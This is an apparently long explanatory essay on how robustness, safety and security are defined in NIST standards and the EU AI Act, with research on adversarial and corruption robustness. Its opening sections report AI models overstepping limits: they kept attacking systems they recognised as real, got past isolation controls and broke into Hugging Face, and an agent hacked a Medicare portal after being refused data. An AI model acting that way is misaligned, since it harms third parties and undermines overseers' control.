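The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Software it published ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model identified its target as real late in its run and stopped.

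Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup around a model. The company concedes that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp, and its remedies address both kinds of failure. It wants test environments to meet the same security standard as its other systems, and it plans more training to correct the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 showed.

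Other accounts chose different words. In *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, whereas Anthropic says that the path to the internet was open and that no model deliberately tried to escape. The title of the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions both security and safety, and the text below it attributes the harm to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. (It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, not an official OECD view.)

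The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real computers, but doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising them. Anthropic benefits from the milder description, although it published the details that count against it and said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator. Six runs are too few to establish that newer models behave better, as Anthropic warns.

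OpenAI described a break-in by its own models mainly as a matter of alignment. During tests in July 2026, the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, whereas Anthropic's models had found access already open. OpenAI's models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

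The models in both companies' tests had been asked to practise hacking, but nobody had asked for any hacking in the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one government body and turned to a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

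In September, OpenAI's security team emailed the agency that runs the portal about a "security vulnerability". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company's spokesperson instead told the press about a review of "misaligned model activity" and models that "took actions we did not intend". Ministers spoke of unauthorised access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information, though he called the impact relatively minor.

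OpenAI's two descriptions are compatible. The portal had a weakness that a human intruder could also have used, which is an ordinary security problem that retraining the agent would not fix. The agent also tended to work around refusals, and might have done so on another website. That is an alignment problem, and it would remain after the portal was fixed.

### Attacker, faulty component or neither

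Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, would have had good reason to treat the agent as an attacker, because something outside the portal was getting past its refusals and reading files without authorization. An analyst watching at the time could hardly have known whether a person or a program was responsible, and the first steps would have been the same either way. But government systems failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

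From OpenAI's side, the agent looks more like a faulty component. It was part of the company's own research system, nobody had tampered with it, and it did something its developers hadn't intended. Under the direction test, the harm was a safety problem for OpenAI because it ran outwards from its system, and a security problem for Services Australia because it ran inwards to the portal.

Under the intent test, the flaw in the portal was already a security problem before the agent arrived, because the test covers weaknesses that no adversary has yet found. The test is hard to apply only to the agent's own conduct, because it is unclear whether a program can mean harm. The agent took steps suited to getting past the refusals, so its behaviour had a purpose in some sense. But that purpose was to answer a question about medicines, and no evidence suggests that damaging the portal was part of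 it.

Anthropic's models fit the description of a faulty component less well. They carried out the kind of attack they had been asked for, but against the wrong target. If a model attacks the wrong target because it was given the wrong address, most of the blame belongs to whoever supplied the address. Opus 4.7 seems more responsible than that, because it noticed signs that it had the wrong target and continued anyway.

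The law has the same difficulty with intent. The Medicare agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the police had not opened an investigation. The government is considering making it an offence for a company to fail to prevent such behaviour, which would avoid the question of what the agent intended. It also plans to make companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that "don't look like traditional security incidents".

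### Harm from a model that nobody has tampered with

Some security bodies already accept that harm from an agent can be a security problem even without an attacker. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The term refers to a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. The cause could be a malicious instruction hidden in an email, but it could also be a badly worded innocent request or a poor model.

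OWASP places the weakness in what the application allows the model to do. The model may have tools it doesn't need, more permissions than its task requires, or the freedom to take serious steps without asking a person. For instance, an assistant that only summarises email shouldn't be able to send any. Qi, Li and colleagues likewise include minimal permissions and isolated environments among the basic components of an agent. In Anthropic's tests, for example, closing the route to the internet would have protected the three organisations regardless of how the models reasoned.

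The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, took a similar position in January 2026 when it asked for public input on the security of AI agents. Its request covers agents that read hostile data and models that someone corrupted during training. It also covers uncompromised models that still take actions harmful to security, for example by following the letter of their instructions in a way nobody wanted. The Medicare agent fits that last description reasonably well.

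Neither document goes as far as the all-causes test. The request for information is a set of questions and doesn't bind anyone to a definition. Its third category still requires harm to security, such as a loss of confidentiality. On a narrow view of integrity, an X-ray model that misjudges images from a new scanner causes no such harm. OWASP's entry is about models that can trigger actions. It would be relevant to the hospital if the ranking model could cancel scans by itself, but not if the model only ranked scans badly.

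### Which of these are failures of robustness

Cloudflare's outage was a clear failure of non-adversarial robustness. The required performance was to keep delivering traffic, the changed condition was an oversized file, and nobody had chosen the file to cause trouble. Tay was a failure of adversarial robustness, if one accepts that curious users can choose inputs to make a system fail. The vending machine falls somewhere between the two, depending on what each customer was trying to do.

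The tests at Anthropic also involved robustness, though less obviously. A model that practises hacking should attack only the systems in the exercise, even if someone has set up the exercise incorrectly. The faulty setup changed the conditions, but nobody had intended it to make the models fail. The research model eventually coped with it, although only after breaking into a real company's application.

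The Medicare agent is the hardest to describe in these terms, because very little had changed. Any agent that does research online will routinely have requests refused by websites. It is more accurate to say that the agent used unacceptable means under normal conditions than that it lacked robustness to being refused, because almost any bad behaviour would count as a robustness failure if engineers could label the circumstances a stress afterwards. To prevent a repeat, engineers would need to change what the agent treats as permissible, and a wider range of test conditions would help only if the tests checked for that.

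## Where standards and laws put it

An agency assessing its risks or a company applying for a certificate has to use the meaning of "security" in the official text, and official texts differ on whether it covers accidents. NIST includes accidents in some of its accounts of security and leaves them out of others, occasionally within a single document. One European Union law includes accidental causes under cybersecurity, while a later one puts accidents under robustness.

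### Worn-out equipment as a security risk

US federal agencies can assess the risks to their information with NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, issued in 2012 under the number SP 800-30. The guide sorts the sources of threats into four types. Adversarial sources are people, companies or states that want to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment, software, or controls such as cooling, caused by ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond what the designers expected. Environmental sources are disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as the power supply. (Bombing appears under environmental sources, because that group consists of events outside the organisation's control, whether or not someone intended them.)

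Several of the hospital's problems fit this list easily. The worn detector is a structural source, since NIST includes sensors among the equipment that can fail and ageing among the causes. The patient surge exhausts the system's resources, and the clerk who deletes the wrong X-rays is an accidental source.

The new scanner is harder to classify. A model given images unlike any in its training data is arguably working outside its expected conditions, which would make this a structural failure. SP 800-30 covers almost any cause, but NIST defines information security risk as risk arising from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. On the narrow view of integrity, the new scanner causes no such loss.

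The guide's example of a server going offline shows why an agency would want all the causes in one assessment. The cause could be a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure, and an agency that looked only for attackers would miss the last three.

NIST includes attacks and accidents in the same risk assessment but uses different methods to estimate how likely they are. For attacks, it recommends looking at the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, and it provides a scale for each. For accidents, it recommends historical evidence and other data, with a single scale for how much of the organisation's computing the event would affect. Attacks need separate treatment partly because attackers react to defences. They may wait, pick a weaker target, spend more or change their method, which NIST calls threat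 shifting. If the hospital locks down its image store, an attacker may try the scanner instead, whereas a detector wears out the same way whether or not the store is locked.

The glossary of SP 800-30 seems narrower than the rest of the guide. It defines cyber security as the ability to protect or defend the use of cyberspace from cyber attacks, and an attack as a kind of malicious activity. NIST took both definitions from a glossary for national security systems. They are consistent with the rest of the guide if information security is the wider field and cyber security is the part concerned with attackers. But many people use the two terms interchangeably, and they would get opposite answers about the worn detector from the glossary and the main text.

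Launius (2020), in *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, gives a practical reason for the wide list. An organisation's leaders decide how much to spend on each protection, so they need to compare the risk from attackers with the risk from floods and mistakes. Launius therefore argues that analysts should combine adversarial and non-adversarial threats in one risk assessment, and notes that risk frameworks from several other bodies also estimate the likelihood of both. This is a good argument for assessing these risks together, but it doesn't establish that all of them are security risks, because it would work just as well if the heading were "risks to our computers".

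### A definition of security modelled on safety

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (SP 800-160, 2022) goes much further, defining security as "freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". It is a guide for engineers who design whole systems, including power plant machinery as well as office computers.

According to a footnote, NIST worded its definition of security to align with a prevailing definition of safety, after the security researcher Ross Anderson observed that connected devices can't be safe without being secure. In a companion volume, NIST defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The two definitions differ mainly in what can be lost, and even that difference is small because SP 800-160 counts people among the assets.

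NIST counts attacks, human errors, faulty components and natural disasters among the conditions that can cause a loss, and it assesses the loss independently of its cause. If a company's confidential data appears on a public website, the company has lost sole possession of it, whether a thief put it there or an employee posted it by mistake.

By this definition, the new scanner can cause a security problem. SP 800-160 includes a system's capability among its assets, and that capability is protected only if the system still meets its performance expectations. The ranking model no longer meets them. The failure also harms the patient with the collapsed lung, who is one of the people the system affects.

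Even the biased model might cause what NIST counts as a loss, which occurs when a system fails to do what its designers intended or what its users expect. In NIST's example, a driver can lose control of a car because the steering fails, which the designers didn't intend, or because an attacker takes over, which the driver doesn't expect. The biased model works as its developers built it, but the radiologists expect it to rank a woman's collapsed lung as high as a man's.

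This is very close to the all-causes test, except that NIST leaves it to a system's stakeholders to decide which assets and consequences fall within the scope of security. A hospital could follow SP 800-160 and still leave distribution shift out of scope, provided it made that choice openly.

The guide's main tool, access control, also covers less than its definition. NIST bases security on authorization, meaning rules about who or what may do which things to which data, and holds that nobody can claim to have achieved security without control over access. Access rules would stop an outsider from altering an X-ray, but they would do nothing about the new scanner, which is allowed to send images to a model that is allowed to score them. The definition covers the scanner problem, but engineers would need methods other than access control for most of the solution.

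SP 800-160 gives the widest official definition of security, and it treats security engineering as part of systems engineering, the discipline of making a whole system work. It doesn't give all this work to a security department, either. It advises against leaving security to security specialists, reprinting a 2013 passage by John Thomas, then president of the International Council on Systems Engineering. Thomas thought his colleagues had been wrong to hand safety, privacy, trust and availability to specialists, who he argued were likely to build safe parts that could still interact in unsafe ways.

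### Robustness and resilience in NIST's AI framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, published in 2023, places robustness under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy, in its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under the framework, robustness includes performance in uses that the developers didn't anticipate. A system in an unexpected setting should also perform in a way that minimises harm to people.

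NIST lists resilience under "secure and resilient" and calls an AI system resilient if it can withstand unexpected harmful events or unforeseen changes in its environment or use. A new scanner changes the model's environment, possibly without warning to the model's developers, so the same problem belongs under both headings.

NIST's framework adds to the difficulty by calling security and resilience distinct while also saying that security includes resilience, along with ways to avoid, resist and recover from attacks. If resilience covers a new scanner, then security does too. Yet the framework's preceding paragraph describes a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use, and the new scanner involves no unauthorized access or use.

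Robustness could sensibly mean that the model keeps scoring the new images correctly, and resilience could mean that it detects when it can't, passes the images to a radiologist, and returns to normal after engineers adjust it. NIST partly supports this division, since it describes resilience as degrading gracefully and returning to normal function. But it also uses the word "withstand", and withstanding a change is hard to distinguish from being robust to it.

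The first draft of the framework, from 2022, drew the line even less clearly. The Responsible AI Institute reproduced the draft's definitions in the comments it sent to NIST. The draft's entry for robustness covered variations in uncontrollable factors, faults in a model's components and errors on new datasets. The next entry, "resilience or security", covered a model's ability to withstand attacks "or, more generally, unexpected changes in its environment or use". The draft called such a model "resilient or secure", as though the two words meant the same.

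In the final version, from 2023, NIST described "secure" separately from "resilient", but it also made resilience a part of security, so the change is smaller than it looks. An engineer who wants to call distribution shift a security problem can cite either version, although the final one better supports an engineer who disagrees.

RAII compared the draft with its own system for assessing AI, which was arranged more simply. That system put robustness, security and safety under one heading, with questions about data drift (gradual change in the data a model receives), acceptance testing, contingency planning and reliability. None of these is specifically about attackers. A combined heading avoids the argument over where robustness belongs, but it could also let an organisation complete the section without thinking much about attacks.

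The framework's wording may change. By July 2026, NIST had posted a notice on its website that it was updating version 1.0. The 2023 text, which puts robustness and resilience under separate headings, remains current until the revised version appears.

NIST's current projects are closer to the narrow meaning of security. The security and resilience page of NIST's *AI Research*, updated in August 2026, gives as examples a classification of attacks on machine learning, a platform for testing defences, and controls for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information in AI systems. It also mentions data centres, secure software development and critical infrastructure. No project on the page is mainly about new equipment or noisy sensors. These examples are weak evidence of how NIST divides its effort, but they suggest what its staff think of when they write "security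 and resilience".

### Accidents and attacks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it separates accidents from attacks more clearly than NIST does. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include many AI systems in medical devices. It requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle.

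Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Developers can meet this requirement partly through redundancy, such as backup plans. They must also deal with feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in data distorted by its own earlier outputs.

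Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act's examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, write that what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness corresponds roughly to the legal requirement of robustness in paragraph 4, and adversarial robustness to the requirement of cybersecurity in paragraph 5. Their examples of distribution shift include an upgrade to a new X-ray machine, so the hospital's scanner would come under paragraph 4. They place denial-of-service attacks under paragraph 5, so an overloaded ranking model is a robustness problem after a motorway pile-up and a cybersecurity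 problem if someone sent the images to overload it.

This is nearly the intent test, but paragraph 5 doesn't mention malice. It requires only that third parties be unauthorised and try to alter what the system does, although Nolte and colleagues, who quote it, describe them as malicious. If users provoked a high-risk chatbot for amusement, as Tay's users did, their motives might not matter. It would be harder to decide whether they were "unauthorised" when the company had invited them to type. Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit best under cybersecurity, which suggests that being allowed to use a system doesn't include being allowed to break its guardrails.

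Lawmakers arrived at this division gradually. Nolte and colleagues trace it to the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines included resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. A Commission white paper in 2020 still treated attacks as a matter of robustness and accuracy. The Commission first put attacks under cybersecurity in its draft of the Act.

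The older arrangement remains in Recital 27, part of the introductory text that explains the Act's purposes. There, technical robustness includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance, which is almost exactly what cybersecurity covers in paragraph 5. Recitals aren't strictly binding, although the EU's Court of Justice has given them considerable weight. Paragraphs 4 and 5 are binding, so the later division should prevail.

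The Act also treats cybersecurity as part of safety. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation by Jugel, a legal officer at the European AI Office, describes the Act as product-safety legislation and cybersecurity as one of its essential requirements. Jugel says a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is by definition not safe, and she tells organisations not to treat cybersecurity as a separate domain when they develop AI. The Act distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity, but the maker of a high-risk system has to meet both requirements before selling it, and Article 15 doesn't require separate teams for them.

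### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which predates the AI Act, defines cybersecurity as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. It defines a cyber threat as any event or action that could damage or disrupt those systems or harm those people, so a flood or a clerk's mistake would qualify.

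Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act doesn't distinguish intentional from unintentional causes, and that its Article 51, on the aims of cybersecurity certificates, expressly includes both. They conclude that the AI Act "artificially splits" an existing concept by assigning unintentional causes to robustness and only intentional ones to cybersecurity.

They think this matters because Article 42(2) of the AI Act links the two laws. Authorities presume that a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. That suggests the wide definition applies to the AI Act too, even though Article 15(5) covers only deliberate attempts, so a company might not know which definition to follow.

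The conflict in the wording is real, but it looks much smaller when a company tries to comply. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a certificate counts only so far as it covers the requirements of Article 15. Suppose the maker of the ranking model has a certificate showing that its backups survive a power cut and that outsiders can't alter stored images. The image protection counts towards paragraph 5. If the certificate doesn't cover images designed to fool the model, the maker has to show separately that the model resists them. The backups are relevant to paragraph 4, but Article 42(2) creates no presumption about robustness, so the maker has to present that evidence again.

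In this example, neither law requires the company to do something the other forbids. A certificate based on the wide definition may cover more than paragraph 5 requires, but that does no harm. Lawmakers can also require protection against attacks, as paragraph 5 does, without limiting the definition of cybersecurity to that. The remaining problems are some duplicated paperwork and the risk that a buyer will think a cybersecurity certificate proves more about an AI system's robustness than it does.

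A difference in the required level of protection could have larger consequences. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while paragraph 5 requires only that they be resilient to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty to guard against accidents is slightly stricter. They suggest that developers can mostly control accidental causes but have less control over attacks by outsiders.

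That explanation fits a software bug better than it fits the new scanner, which the hospital bought without asking the model's developer. The difference may also be smaller in practice, because the general duty in paragraph 1 is an "appropriate level" of both. Other articles require developers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and they allow some risk to remain. Still, the law's wording is no tougher on attacks than on accidents.

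### Dates and technical standards

Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. When Jugel gave her presentation, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI embedded in regulated products. An amending law has since postponed those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date, for AI in regulated products, would probably apply to the ranking model if its maker sells it as a medical device.

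Article 15 sets no test or threshold, so a developer can't tell from the law how far the AUROC may fall when a hospital changes its scanner. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards organisations to supply such details in technical standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that companies following it comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 30, 2025, but they were still in preparation when Jugel described them that year.

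Like the Act, the Commission's request lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Jugel also lists them as separate topics for standards. She adds that the European organisations build on international standards where they can, provided these fit the Act's aims and cover the same types of risk.

International standards don't always separate robustness from security in the same way. Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, lists adversarial data among the threats to robustness, along with unseen, biased and invalid data, outside interference and environmental conditions. A company that followed this list would test deliberately altered X-rays as part of its robustness work, but to comply with the AI Act it would have to present the same results under cybersecurity. This is manageable if one team runs the tests, but if the work is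 split between two teams, each could assume the other had done them.

As of late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on AI robustness, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks. The report describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which covers both attacks and accidents. Tamponi and colleagues consider the report too general to guide a particular developer and want further standards for individual fields. A medical standard could specify which scanner changes a system must withstand, which would be more useful to a hospital than a ruling on whether such changes are a security matter.

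Nolte and colleagues point out another difficulty for standards writers. Researchers usually measure a model's robustness, but Article 15 applies to the whole system, including its sensors, databases, network connections and user interface. They argue that developers should assess each component and then combine the results. This would involve machine-learning specialists for the new scanner, hardware engineers for the worn detector and network engineers for the surge, although all three stresses come under paragraph 4.

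### Accidents in telecoms security reports

EU security reporting for telecommunications includes incidents that no attacker caused. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, groups incidents by cause into system failures, human errors, natural events and malicious acts. If a storm brings down a phone network, the outage can therefore appear in the security statistics.

Regulators can use such statistics to see which causes most often interrupt service, but not to decide whether an accidental outage is a security problem, since accidents are counted only because the reporting rules include them. If system failures caused a large share of outages, that would show that accidents matter to phone users, and a telecoms company could reasonably respond by hiring more reliability engineers. Outage statistics are also a poor guide to distribution shift, because there is no outage to report if the ranking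 model keeps running but gives collapsed lungs middling scores.

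## Whether accidental and deliberate failures are the same technical problem

If one repair protected the ranking model both from a new scanner and from someone altering X-rays, it would make sense to give both problems to one team. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. Accidental and deliberate failures are related, and for random noise the relation is close enough to calculate. But a repair for one often does little for the other, and sometimes makes it worse.

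### Average loss and largest loss

Engineers who worry about accidents usually try to minimise the expected loss. The loss, L, is a number that measures how bad an answer is, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If f is the model, x an image, y the right answer and c a change such as blur or lower contrast, the goal is to

minimise E[ L(f(c(x)), y) ].

E stands for an average over the images the hospital is likely to receive and the changes likely to affect them, weighted by how often each occurs, so a very rare change counts for almost nothing.

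Engineers who worry about an attacker try to minimise the largest loss that the attacker could cause. If A is the set of changes the attacker is able to make, such as every change too small for a radiologist to notice, the goal is to

minimise E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over every δ in A.

For each image, the attacker picks the change δ that does the most damage, however rarely it would occur by chance. The measure still averages over images because this attacker doesn't choose the patient. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) calls performance under chance changes "average-case" and performance under attack "worst-case".

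The two goals can favour different models. Suppose the hospital's scanners produce ten contrast settings equally often. Model A misses 2% of collapsed lungs at every setting, while Model B misses none at nine settings and 15% at the tenth. Model B is better on average, missing only 1.5%. But an attacker who can choose the setting will choose the tenth, where Model A is much better.

### A fault that occurs once in a million images

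Qi, Huang and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. Suppose one pattern of dead pixels makes the ranking model score a collapsed lung as healthy, and the pattern appears by chance in one image in a million. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would expect to see it about once a decade and could sensibly spend its money on other problems. But someone with access to the image store could write the pattern into any image.

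A frequency estimate such as "once a decade" is useful only for accidents, because attackers change their methods, as NIST's guide to risk assessment recognises. Qi, Huang and colleagues warn that even for accidents, the record of past failures can miss rare disasters. Researchers also judge the two kinds of repair differently. One successful attack can largely discredit a defence, but nobody would discard a noise filter because it failed on one image.

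The attacker gains the full factor of a million only if he knows that the fault exists and can produce its trigger. If the fault depended on an unusually shaped ribcage, someone tampering with the scanner could hardly trigger it on demand.

Even so, the example suggests that one repair may not fix both accidental and deliberate failures. If engineers reduce the frequency of a fault from one image in a thousand to one in a million, they greatly improve reliability, but they may not reduce an attacker's success rate at all.

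### How errors in noise predict the nearest error

The best argument that the two problems are related comes from geometry. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that it is not surprising that attackers can fool image classifiers with such tiny changes, given how often the same classifiers fail on randomly noisy images.

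In their argument, an image is a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and therefore a point in n-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer. Near a correctly classified image there is a boundary beyond which the classifier gives a wrong answer. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the image.

Now add Gaussian noise, which means shifting each of the n numbers by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Most of this movement runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. Only the part that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The share p of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is therefore

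p = 1 − Φ(d / s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

The last factor is the (1 − p) quantile of the standard normal distribution. For an error rate p of 1%, it is about 2.33, so with s = 0.1 the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23.

The noise itself is much longer than that. Its typical length is s√n, because it is made of n independent shifts of about s each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with s = 0.1 has a length of about 39, roughly 170 times the distance to the nearest error. (Ford and colleagues work the example for much smaller images with 3,072 numbers, where the noise has a length of about 5.54.)

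If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of this strength typically shifts each value by about 25 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which anyone would see as heavy grain. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly, shifts each value by less than a fifth of a level. In practice, an attacker would change some values by a whole level and leave most alone, but the result would still be almost invisible. The attacker needs a much smaller change because he can choose its direction, while nearly all of the random noise is in directions that don't move the image toward an error.

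A model's errors on noisy images are therefore evidence about its security. If a hospital finds that the ranking model misjudges 1% of grainy X-rays, it can infer that small deliberate changes would probably fool the model too.

Suppose the hospital improves the model until it fails on only one noisy image in a million, at the same noise level. The quantile rises from 2.33 to about 4.75, and the distance to the nearest error grows from 0.23 to about 0.48. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of ten thousand, but the distance an attacker has to cover has only doubled, and the attack is still invisible. So the geometry that connects the two problems also explains why a model can be reliable enough under noise for practical purposes and still be vulnerable to attack.

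### Where the boundary is not flat

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. They used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which is larger and has 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier failed 1% of the time, then ran an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the nearest error the attack found was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary.

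Individual images could differ considerably from this prediction. For a photograph of a panda, a classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at s = 0.08, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of about 0.25. The attack found one at 0.19. When the attack could aim for any wrong answer, it found an error at a distance of only 0.024, where the classifier labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

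Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gets a share p of noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within s × Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error. With the numbers above, at least half of the grainy X-rays would be within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, since any other shape with the same error rate brings the errors closer.

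But the theorem is about distances from noisy images, and an attacker usually starts with a clean one. A boundary can bend away from the clean image while the noisy images further out remain as vulnerable as before. Ford and colleagues found such a case in a model that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Its developers had used adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking a model as it learns and training it to classify the attacked images correctly. The model resisted small deliberate changes better than an ordinary one, but it did no better in random noise.

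The formula is also limited to Gaussian noise. It fits the hospital's failing detector fairly well, but it doesn't apply to the new scanner, which changes the contrast of every image in a consistent way, or to the patient surge, which doesn't change images at all. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, similarly reports that greater robustness to small deliberate changes provably brings greater robustness to random noise, but that for many natural shifts, the distances attackers and defenders use don't match the way the data varies. Researchers therefore can't use attacks to measure the worst case for those shifts.

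### Fog, blur and a defence that failed

In 2019, image researchers mostly used "robustness" to mean robustness to attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test without an attacker, ImageNet-C, by corrupting ImageNet's photographs in 15 ways, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure how well models handle changes that weren't in their training data.

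Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network's errors on corrupted images as a percentage of the errors made by AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When they counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its greater accuracy had not made it more robust.

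Slight changes to an image could also alter the networks' answers. In a companion test, a smaller network called ResNet-18 classified each frame of sequences in which an image changed size slightly from one frame to the next. Its answer changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, although nobody had selected the frames to cause this.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's most relevant result for a hospital concerns adversarial logit pairing, a training method meant to protect large image classifiers from attack. Other researchers had bypassed it in 2018. Hendrycks and Dietterich took a ResNet-50 that the method's developers had fine-tuned with it and tested the model on noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. Its answers changed about 41% less often than before the fine-tuning. The method was among the better protections available against ordinary small changes to an image, though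 it was nearly worthless against a determined attacker. Qi, Huang and colleagues worry that an organisation interested only in strong defences would discard an easy improvement like this one.

Ford and colleagues applied the same 15 kinds of corruption to tiny photographs and compared an ordinary classifier, one with adversarial training, and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. Both training methods improved the overall score, with adversarial training helping more with blur and noise training helping more with noise. But both did much worse than the ordinary classifier in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary classifier was right 85.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

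The hospital's new scanner changes the contrast of the images. A security team that used adversarial training to protect the ranking model from altered images could therefore have made the model worse on the new scanner, and the team wouldn't find out by running more attacks. This is only a possibility, because tiny photographs at extremely low contrast are fairly different from chest X-rays whose contrast has changed slightly.

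Ford and colleagues also came across a failure by accident. A classifier trained on noise correctly classified 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures when they added the noise in the computer's memory. It correctly classified only 10% of the published copies of the same pictures, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as JPEG files. JPEG compression leaves traces that people can hardly see, and those traces undid most of what the training had achieved. A barely visible change can evidently ruin a classifier's accuracy even when nobody designed it to do so.

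They nevertheless thought that the two groups of researchers were "attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". The evidence supports this for noise and, to a lesser degree, for blur, but not for fog and contrast. As a practical compromise, they recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also test it on corrupted images. Robustness to noise is much easier to test than robustness to attacks, and several published defences that had only made attacks harder to compute, without removing the errors, showed no improvement on noisy images.

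### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes, such as fog, blur or attacks, carries over to new, unmodified photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, for which other researchers had collected new photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual scenes.

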